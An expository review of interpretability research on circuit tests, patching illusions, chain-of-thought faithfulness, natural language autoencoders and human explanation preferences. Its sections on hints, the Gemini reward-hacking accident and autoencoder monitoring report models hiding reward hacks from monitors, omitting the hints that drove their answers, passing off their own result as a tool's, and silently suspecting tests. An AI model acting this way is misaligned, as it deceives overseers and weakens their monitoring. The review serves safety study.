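This is good evidence that the model has an intermediate step for the state, and that a later step combines the state with the request for a capital. A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain the answer "Sacramento". The result is also more informative than just stopping the model from saying "Austin", since almost any serious damage can do that, but very few changes would make it name the right capital of a different state. The result doesn't rule out a direct association as well, and Lindsey and colleagues think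 the model uses both routes.

The main limit is that the features come from a substitute model, which the researchers trained to imitate part of each layer of Claude using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They made the swap in Claude itself, so Claude's own answer changed. But their diagram of how one feature leads to another describes the substitute, which doesn't reproduce Claude perfectly. A substitute can also get the right outputs by different steps, like the two programs that both reach 5,050. Barez and colleagues therefore say that anyone who builds a circuit from such features must also check how faithfully the substitute matches the original model.

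The example may not be typical, either. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Three tests for a circuit

A swap tests one step of an explanation. To test a whole circuit, researchers still use three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a language model, does the same kind of task as the one about Ana and Ben. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go shopping, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The circuit consists of 26 of these heads, which find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and copy the other.

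Let *F* be the average amount by which the correct name outscores the wrong one. *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *K* is a set of components from *C*.

- The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so that it does the task about as well as the model.
- It is complete if |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every *K*, the condition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later adopted.
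- It is minimal if, for every component *v*, there is some *K* without *v* for which |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is large, so that every component matters at least sometimes.

Wang and colleagues removed a component by replacing its activation with an average over similar sentences, each containing three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. They had also tried setting activations to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a typical value that isn't zero.

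The criteria can conflict. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism, each able to do the task alone, and a third part that does nothing. *F* is 3 if at least one copy works and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | Difference from the model | Largest difference after removing the same parts | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Both copies | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both copies and the idle part | 0 | 0 | No |

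All three circuits (each copy alone, and both together) are perfectly faithful. A single copy is simpler than both, but it wrongly predicts that the model will fail if someone removes that copy. Both copies together are complete, and they are also minimal, but only because the definition lets us remove one copy before testing whether the parts of the other matter.

The same conflict appeared in GPT-2. The model scored 3.56, and the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46, or 13%. A smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head differed from the model by only 0.1, so it is the better explanation by faithfulness and simplicity. But when Wang and colleagues removed groups of heads from both the model and the circuits, the model still did the task much better than the smaller circuit, while the 26-head circuit usually stayed close to the model.

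The larger circuit was also incomplete. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found one that made the circuit's score differ from the model's by 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal score. The smaller circuit did about as badly. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but it was easy to pass, since some heads changed the score by only about 1%.

The circuit did help to predict a new kind of mistake. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating the correct name should lead it to make more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying that Mary, the correct name, had a good day. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

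### Backup pathways

Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Movers, perform the last step in the circuit. They attend mostly to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. Removing all three lowered the score by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contribute little to the answer or do something else, took over the copying.

Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for a set of components as

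1 − (performance without the components) / (normal performance).

By that measure, the Name Movers score only 0.05, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. A hospital's connection to the power grid would also score low if a generator started as soon as somebody cut the cable. The score would correctly predict that the lights stay on after the cut, but it would not show that the grid had been powering them before.

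This is a problem for any causal standard based only on whether removing a factor changes the output. Wang and colleagues avoided it by changing only what a head sent directly to the output, while the other heads still received its normal activation. The backup heads therefore did not respond, and the Name Movers' contribution was obvious. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop redundant parts.

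### Edits that wake an unused pathway

An intervention can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that returns its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third determines the output.

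Suppose instead that we patch the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. With an input of 3, we set the activation along this direction to the value it has when the input is 5. The neurons change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3, or 5. This is the same output we would get by changing the input to 5, but the patch didn't change the third neuron, which normally carries the answer. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron and added half of it to the second, which is normally dormant.

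Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They searched automatically for a direction that records which name comes first, in a layer that earlier work had found to matter little for this task. They patched in activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

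| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that later layers can't read | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, yet patching one direction within the layer removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output on its own eliminated most of the effect, as it did in the small network. Patching a direction from the main channel between layers reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means the model usually switched to the wrong name. This direction still reduced the preference by 127.5% without the equivalent part.

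The layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on later layers. A search that optimizes only for a change in the output can combine one of these with a dormant direction.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the search method, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

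The first objection is right about the network with three neurons. The activation along the supposedly illusory direction is *x*/√2 and its weight in the output is √2, so the direction contributes *x*. The contributions from the rest of the layer add up to zero. We could therefore describe this direction as the one that carries the answer, which would be consistent with the network's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels in this example depend on the choice of coordinates.

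They answer that redescribing a real model in this way would mean mixing activations from different components, which is much less natural. Another possible objection is that the layer in GPT-2 carries the information twice, in two directions that normally cancel, which would explain why patching the whole layer did so little. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because, they say, nearly every layer of this kind between two communicating components would need such a cancelling pair. Their argument seems stronger for GPT-2 than for the small network, but it isn't conclusive because it relies on a judgement about how a network would plausibly work.

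The problem also affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that changing a layer's weights could edit a fact even when other tests suggested that the fact wasn't stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, so edits to facts may also work by activating a dormant pathway. If editing a layer makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, this doesn't show that the layer originally stored the tower's location.

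### Which claims the evidence allows

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by claiming less. *What's your Use Case?* (2023) proposed breaking the goal of a full causal account into separate claims, each with its own kind of test. Joshi and colleagues do something similar with Pearl's three levels, and their example of a model that refuses harmful requests also covers what each kind of evidence leaves open:

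| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one harmful prompt | The claim about that prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

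To get from the second row to a claim about "the refusal mechanism", researchers need evidence that no other part of the model could do the same job. To get from successful steering to "the model represents refusal", they need evidence that the direction affects refusal and little else, and that it keeps working on different kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which takes a magnet rather than more careful looking or weighing.

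The finding that 53.5% of published claims could be read too strongly needs some caution, because a language model did the initial labelling and people checked only 43 of the 186 claims against the papers. Words such as "encodes" were also counted as strong causal claims, although many researchers use them loosely. Excluding cases that depended only on such wording conventions lowered the figure to 47%.

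Even a claim at the right level depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu audited ten papers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026). None had a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims. Eight relied wholly or partly on a good test score, such as high faithfulness, without separately explaining why that score would identify the cause. For example, treating each sparse-autoencoder feature as a separate cause assumes that the autoencoder's dictionary of features divides things up the way the model does. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one for the same model, which makes that assumption doubtful.

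The audit is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. The auditors chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The auditors also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger sample had a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and other basic details, so they could not have seen one. Six of the original ten papers discussed their assumptions to some extent. The audit also criticises Wang and colleagues for not dealing with parallel pathways, but they devised the completeness test to address that problem and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

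Lin and Liu's recommendation is sensible even if the counts are rough. They want authors to say whether they are making a causal claim, explain what supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if an assumption were false. One assumption in the Texas experiment is that the California features acted through the pathway Claude normally uses for states. Researchers could test this by activating the features only as strongly as an ordinary sentence about California does, and checking whether later features respond as they do to that sentence. If they don't, the answer "Sacramento" would still show that the researchers could control Claude's output, but it would be much weaker evidence of how Claude normally gets from Dallas to Austin.

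## Tests of explanations that language models write

Researchers did a lot of work to replace Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California for a single prompt, whereas any chatbot will explain its own answer within seconds. These explanations are nearly always coherent because language models learn to write by imitating coherent text, so their coherence is poor evidence that they correctly describe what produced the answer.

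Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, usually makes the answers more accurate and reads like a record of how the model reached them.

### Adding a hint

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is a record of the model's reasoning by adding something to a question that could change the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They run the model with and without the remark and keep the questions on which its answer switches to B. If the remark caused the switch, a complete account of the reasoning should mention it.

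Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a hint, either by suggesting an answer or by first showing worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). On a set of 13 reasoning tasks, the models' accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

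Those models had no special training in reasoning at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

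These figures include a correction for answers that change by chance. Suppose each question has four options, and after a hint is added, the answer switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the two other options on 40. Those 40 switches average 20 per option, so chance also accounts for about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option, and the hint caused about 180. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 45 cases, the corrected rate is 45/180, or 25%.

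Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of omission in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they asked it for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave one. When the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers warn that this behaviour is brittle, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such omissions happen in ordinary use.

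### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argued in 2024 that many tests like these measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness. They reasoned that the tests only compare some of the model's outputs with others, after changing the input or the explanation, and so don't show what happened inside the model.

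For example, two language models could make the same loan decisions and write the same explanations every time, but reach those decisions by different steps, like the two programs that both output 5,050. Both models would get the same result on every test of outputs, even if the explanations described the steps of only one model.

The argument applies most directly to tests that only look for contradictions. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered "yes" to both and wrote a reasonable-looking argument each time. This happened on 13% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude therefore rarely contradicted itself, but a model can be consistent and still give the wrong reasons for every answer.

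Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a finer measure. It uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the answer among the input words, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two. If "district N" gets most of the credit for a refusal but hardly any for its explanation, the score is low. They describe this, too, as a measure of self-consistency.

Their argument casts more doubt on passed tests than on failed ones. If adding a hint changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, we know the explanation omitted a cause, even without looking inside the model. But an explanation can omit a cause without describing the process falsely, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava pointed out in late 2025. In their experiments with Llama and Gemma models, many explanations that failed the hint test were rated faithful on other tests, including more than half for some models.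 Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed longer answers, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

This is a fair objection to treating the 75% of explanations that don't mention the hint as false. But it is less reassuring to someone who reads an explanation to find out whether the model followed a hint.

Another answer to Parcalabescu and Frank is to look inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues, who did the Texas experiment, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, so the answer was 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The researchers' diagram of the model's features suggested that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 is 4, although its chain of thought looks like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.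 Comparing outputs could show that the user's answer affected the model's answer, but not how the model used it.

Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's parameters to make it forget one reasoning step, then asked the question again without a chain of thought. The answer often changed, which suggests that the model had relied on what the step stated. Like other edits to parameters, though, the change might also have damaged something else. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking how reliable the existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are.

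### Reasoning text as working memory

A chain of thought can cause an answer and still explain it poorly. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a person who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. The person depends on the words on the board because they have nothing else to work from. But the words needn't record the calculations between one word and the next, and the person may write them in a private code.

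Their mathematical example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, and it needs each number to work out the next. Yet the list doesn't explain how it got 42, which is

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and would still report 42. Changing the written numbers would change the answer, but someone who took them literally would misunderstand them.

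This explains how a text can pass a causal test and still fail as a description, but it doesn't show that real models use such codes. Levy and colleagues state flatly that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite support only the weaker claim that it often leaves out or misstates something. Anthropic's researchers are similarly cautious when they investigate misbehaviour. They read the reasoning but also check how the behaviour changes in similar runs.

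### A training accident at Google

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

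During training, words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the words in the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the penalty was working.

As a rough estimate, if hacks became 26% more common, then for every 100 hacks at the start (89 openly discussed and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 openly discussed and 46 silent). The number of silent hacks would have quadrupled, while the number of open ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. This suggests that much of the 61% drop came from the model mentioning its hacks more briefly or in different words.

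Google also looked at a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison works like an intervention and is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although it involves only two runs.

The words had been a useful correlate of hacking, much as living in district N was of refusal. Penalizing the words directly weakened that link. Google says it avoids training against its monitors, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same post reports that Argon can often write reasoning that gets past a monitor when it has a motive to, but that doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. That fits the whiteboard comparison, since a model that needs the text for its calculation has less freedom to leave things out.

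### Translating activations into text

A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what a model chooses to write. Probes do this, but each one answers only a question that somebody thought of in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the natural language autoencoder to produce an open-ended description instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

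1. The researchers run the model on some text and record its activation at one layer, for one token.
2. The verbaliser, a full copy of the model, receives this activation in the place where a word would normally enter the network. It writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer in question, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
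4. The researchers compare the rebuilt activation with the original and adjust both copies.

If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, the verbaliser's reward is

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

so a description earns more if it leads to a closer match. The reconstructor learns by ordinary fitting, because the right answer is known. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that scored best.

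The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²).

This score is 0 for a system that always outputs the mean activation and 1 for one that reconstructs every activation perfectly. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the description to be readable, so two copies of the same model could, in principle, develop a code that looks like gibberish to everyone else. To prevent this, the researchers trained the verbaliser, before the main training, on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, and trained the reconstructor to rebuild the activations from those summaries. This step alone reached 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial writing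 style. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points, or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing quality declined steadily during training.

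### From rabbit to mouse

The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has "to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line.

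They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they used the difference, Δ, to change the model's own activation:

*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α sets the strength of the edit. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

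The push may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment, in the test with odd and even numbers, avoids this problem. The researchers edited the description to say that the code penalised even numbers instead of rewarding them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't name any number, and a random push of the same kind had less effect.

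Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the push carries the content of the edit into the model, and the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects the answer, but not whether that state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain output. The weaker reading seems safer, because all three would produce the same result.

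### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "California" for activations about Texas and "Texas" for activations about California. The reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild both kinds of activation perfectly, even though every description was false. They contrast reconstruction with the Texas experiment, where the test was separate from the explanation.

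Such a complete swap is unlikely, since both copies start from sensible summaries. A description that gets the topic right but the details wrong is much more likely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested for this in one released autoencoder. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared an activation's own description with eight descriptions from other conversations. The reconstructor matched the activation to its own description in all 320 comparisons.

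Denamganaï then replaced the rival descriptions with copies of the right one, each altered to make a single claim false. The reconstructor now picked the original only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is compatible with guessing. The reconstructor also had an advantage over human readers, who can't compare a description with the true activation.

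The likely cause is that training never requires the verbaliser to rule out close alternatives, and Denamganaï suggests adding comparisons with them to the reward. A private code seems less likely, because having an unrelated language model reword the descriptions did only 2.1% as much harm as substituting the description of a different activation.

The test treats the autoencoder's own description as the true one and checks only claims that can be confirmed or refuted from the conversation. Claims about what the model was planning or trying to do matter most to a safety researcher, but they are harder to check and remain untested.

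### Unsupported claims and a different reward

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. A description can become more informative and less accurate at the same time, however, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found both in September 2026. They used one language model to answer questions about a text from the description alone, and to check every claim in the description against the text. For Anthropic's four released autoencoders, the results were:

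| Model explained | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the description taken up by those claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but the three names it contained were invented.

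These percentages don't mean that more than three-quarters of the claims are false. If a description mentions a rabbit because the model is planning a rhyme, the claim may be true of the activation even though the word isn't in the text. For a similar reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* doesn't call even implausible claims false. For example, a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong but could still reflect something in the computation, though this is harder to argue for an invented surname.

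Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing defects increased. A combined index of the two correlated with reconstruction at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes worse descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their own autoencoders was substantial but stayed roughly flat. Both results contradict the hope that training on reconstruction would gradually remove the errors.

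Part of the problem may be that some true information does not raise the reward. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. The reconstructor must choose a single direction. If it always chooses left, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The best possible average without the description is also 2, so the description does not improve the reward.

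Lek and colleagues propose a different reward in a method called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy activation lies halfway between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as "right", and the verbaliser is rewarded for it. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept most of the original method's gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects. But it still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, whether or not the description is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may continue to reward unsupported wording.

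### Checking the descriptions against other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes rather than their details. In their tests, a claim that a text concerned Korean historical records was more likely to be right than a claim that it named a particular king. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to reliably check any single claim.

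The researchers also use the descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they test in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This check is particularly convincing because the faulty data existed independently of the autoencoder, and the search could easily have found nothing.

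In another case, the researchers gave the model a simple sum whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had produced it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. A diagram of the model's features supported this account, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question.

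Outside researchers have tested the released autoencoders too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations for single words. If Paris relates to France as Rome does to Italy, then Paris minus France plus Italy should give something like Rome. At the most informative position, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The researchers also used models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's revealed the word in most cases. Arbitrary labels would be unlikely to produce these results, so the descriptions seem to follow the content of the activations. The tests don't show whether the descriptions are right about how the model uses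 that content.

That question is hardest to settle when the description concerns something nobody can observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for signs that Claude thought a conversation was a test but didn't mention it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5% of conversations. On seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned any suspicion. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the activations towards "this is a test", and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

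Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording how artificial a prompt looks would respond to all these changes just as a belief about being tested would. One of the original results gives their objection some support. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two as showing awareness of a test, and in both the user and Claude were discussing how to design evaluations.

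## Experiments on which explanations people prefer and what they do with them

Most people who read an explanation of an AI model's output can't look inside the model or intervene on it, so they judge the explanation by how it reads, much as they would any other. Psychologists have studied such judgements for decades, with particular attention to simplicity.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on an imaginary planet. An alien called Treda has two symptoms, soreness and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both. Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

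This may be sound reasoning rather than a taste for simplicity. If each disease affects 50 of the 750 aliens, independently of the others, an alien is 15 times as likely to have Tritchet's syndrome as to have both of the other diseases. Lombrozo therefore told other students how common each disease was, and varied the numbers so that having both of the other diseases was sometimes more likely than having Tritchet's syndrome. In another version, students watched screens of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading numbers.

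| Which explanation was more probable | Chose one disease after reading numbers | Chose one disease after watching cases |
|---|---|---|
| One disease, by 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| Two diseases, by 10 to 9 | 89% | 59% |
| Two diseases, by 2 to 1 | 67% | 56% |
| Two diseases, by 10 to 1 | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the numbers, but they started with a strong preference for the one-disease explanation. Lombrozo estimated that the pair of diseases had to be about four times as probable as the single disease before students would split evenly between the two explanations, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. For the students who watched cases, the pair had to be only about twice as probable. Each percentage comes from only 18 or 27 students, so the individual figures are rough.

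Students may have used simplicity instead of calculating how many aliens had both diseases, which requires multiplying two frequencies. In one condition, Lombrozo told them that about 73 aliens had both diseases, compared with 50 who had Tritchet's syndrome. Only 17% then chose the single disease, whereas 61% chose it when given the same frequencies without the figure of 73. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) similarly suggest that people may use simplicity as a cue to probabilities they are unsure of.

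Choosing the simple explanation also seemed to distort what students remembered. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as Tritchet's syndrome, students who had watched cases and chosen the syndrome estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was just under 7%. Lombrozo thinks choosing the syndrome led students to overestimate it, because they didn't overestimate it when it was a reasonable choice. That seems likely, though she didn't assign the choices at random.

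*Inside Ockham's Razor* investigates the mechanism behind this preference. Vrantsidis, one of its authors, stresses that it is important to consider absent or unmentioned causes, according to Neuroscience News. In the 2-to-1 condition of the alien example, more than a third of aliens had Morad's disease and more than a third had a Humel infection, so if Treda has only Tritchet's syndrome, she must have neither of those. About 20 of the 750 aliens would have Tritchet's syndrome alone, and about 93 would have only the other two diseases. Taking absent diseases into account therefore makes the pair more than four times as probable as Tritchet's syndrome alone, rather than twice as probable.

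### When people prefer more causes

Lombrozo measured an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) compared this measure with a count of only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. In four experiments, people's preferences followed the second measure. For example, a patient's tiredness and weight loss could be explained by insomnia and loss of appetite, which are two unexplained causes. They could also be explained by depression that causes both insomnia and loss of appetite. This explanation has three causes, but only depression is unexplained, so it is simpler by the second measure.

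In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues studied answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum, to questions such as why college tuition has risen and why doctors sometimes catch Ebola from their patients. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, people rated each answer for quality and for 20 other properties, and more complex answers tended to get higher quality ratings. The researchers had predicted the opposite, according to Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017).

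Complex answers on a forum might come from people who know more. To address this, a follow-up experiment gave people either one of two causal mechanisms or both, and they preferred both. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* adds that people rated explanations partly by how expert the writer seemed.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Tritchet's syndrome accounts for all of Treda's symptoms, so a second disease adds nothing, whereas one mechanism rarely accounts for the whole rise in tuition fees, so a second helps explain the rest. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) describe two opposing considerations: simple explanations are generally more probable before the data are considered, but complex ones often fit the data better. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim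 and Oppenheimer propose instead that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes connect to their effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. Their preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as in Treda's case. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed with a third arrangement.

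High ratings for longer explanations don't show that people think them more probable. "Both mechanisms raised tuition fees" can't be more probable than "the first mechanism raised tuition fees", but it can still be a better answer. Surveys of preferences also can't settle whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

### Liking, relying and predicting

Studies of AI explanations often mix up three outcomes: whether people like the explanation, whether they rely on the model's output, and whether they can predict what the model will do next. Suppose a refused loan applicant reads the invented story about her job history and savings. She may find it satisfying and accept the refusal as fair. But if she then keeps the same job for two years, saves hard and applies again with the same income and debt, expecting approval, the model will refuse her again.

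Even a test of prediction can miss a bad explanation. The district explanation would do well on such a test unless researchers asked what happens when an applicant moves house.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Martens and colleagues had a language model turn Shapley values and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for Shapley values and 90% for counterfactuals. The stories based on Shapley values also tended to improve people's understanding of the explained model's reasoning considerably, but they had no effect on how often people agreed with its decisions.

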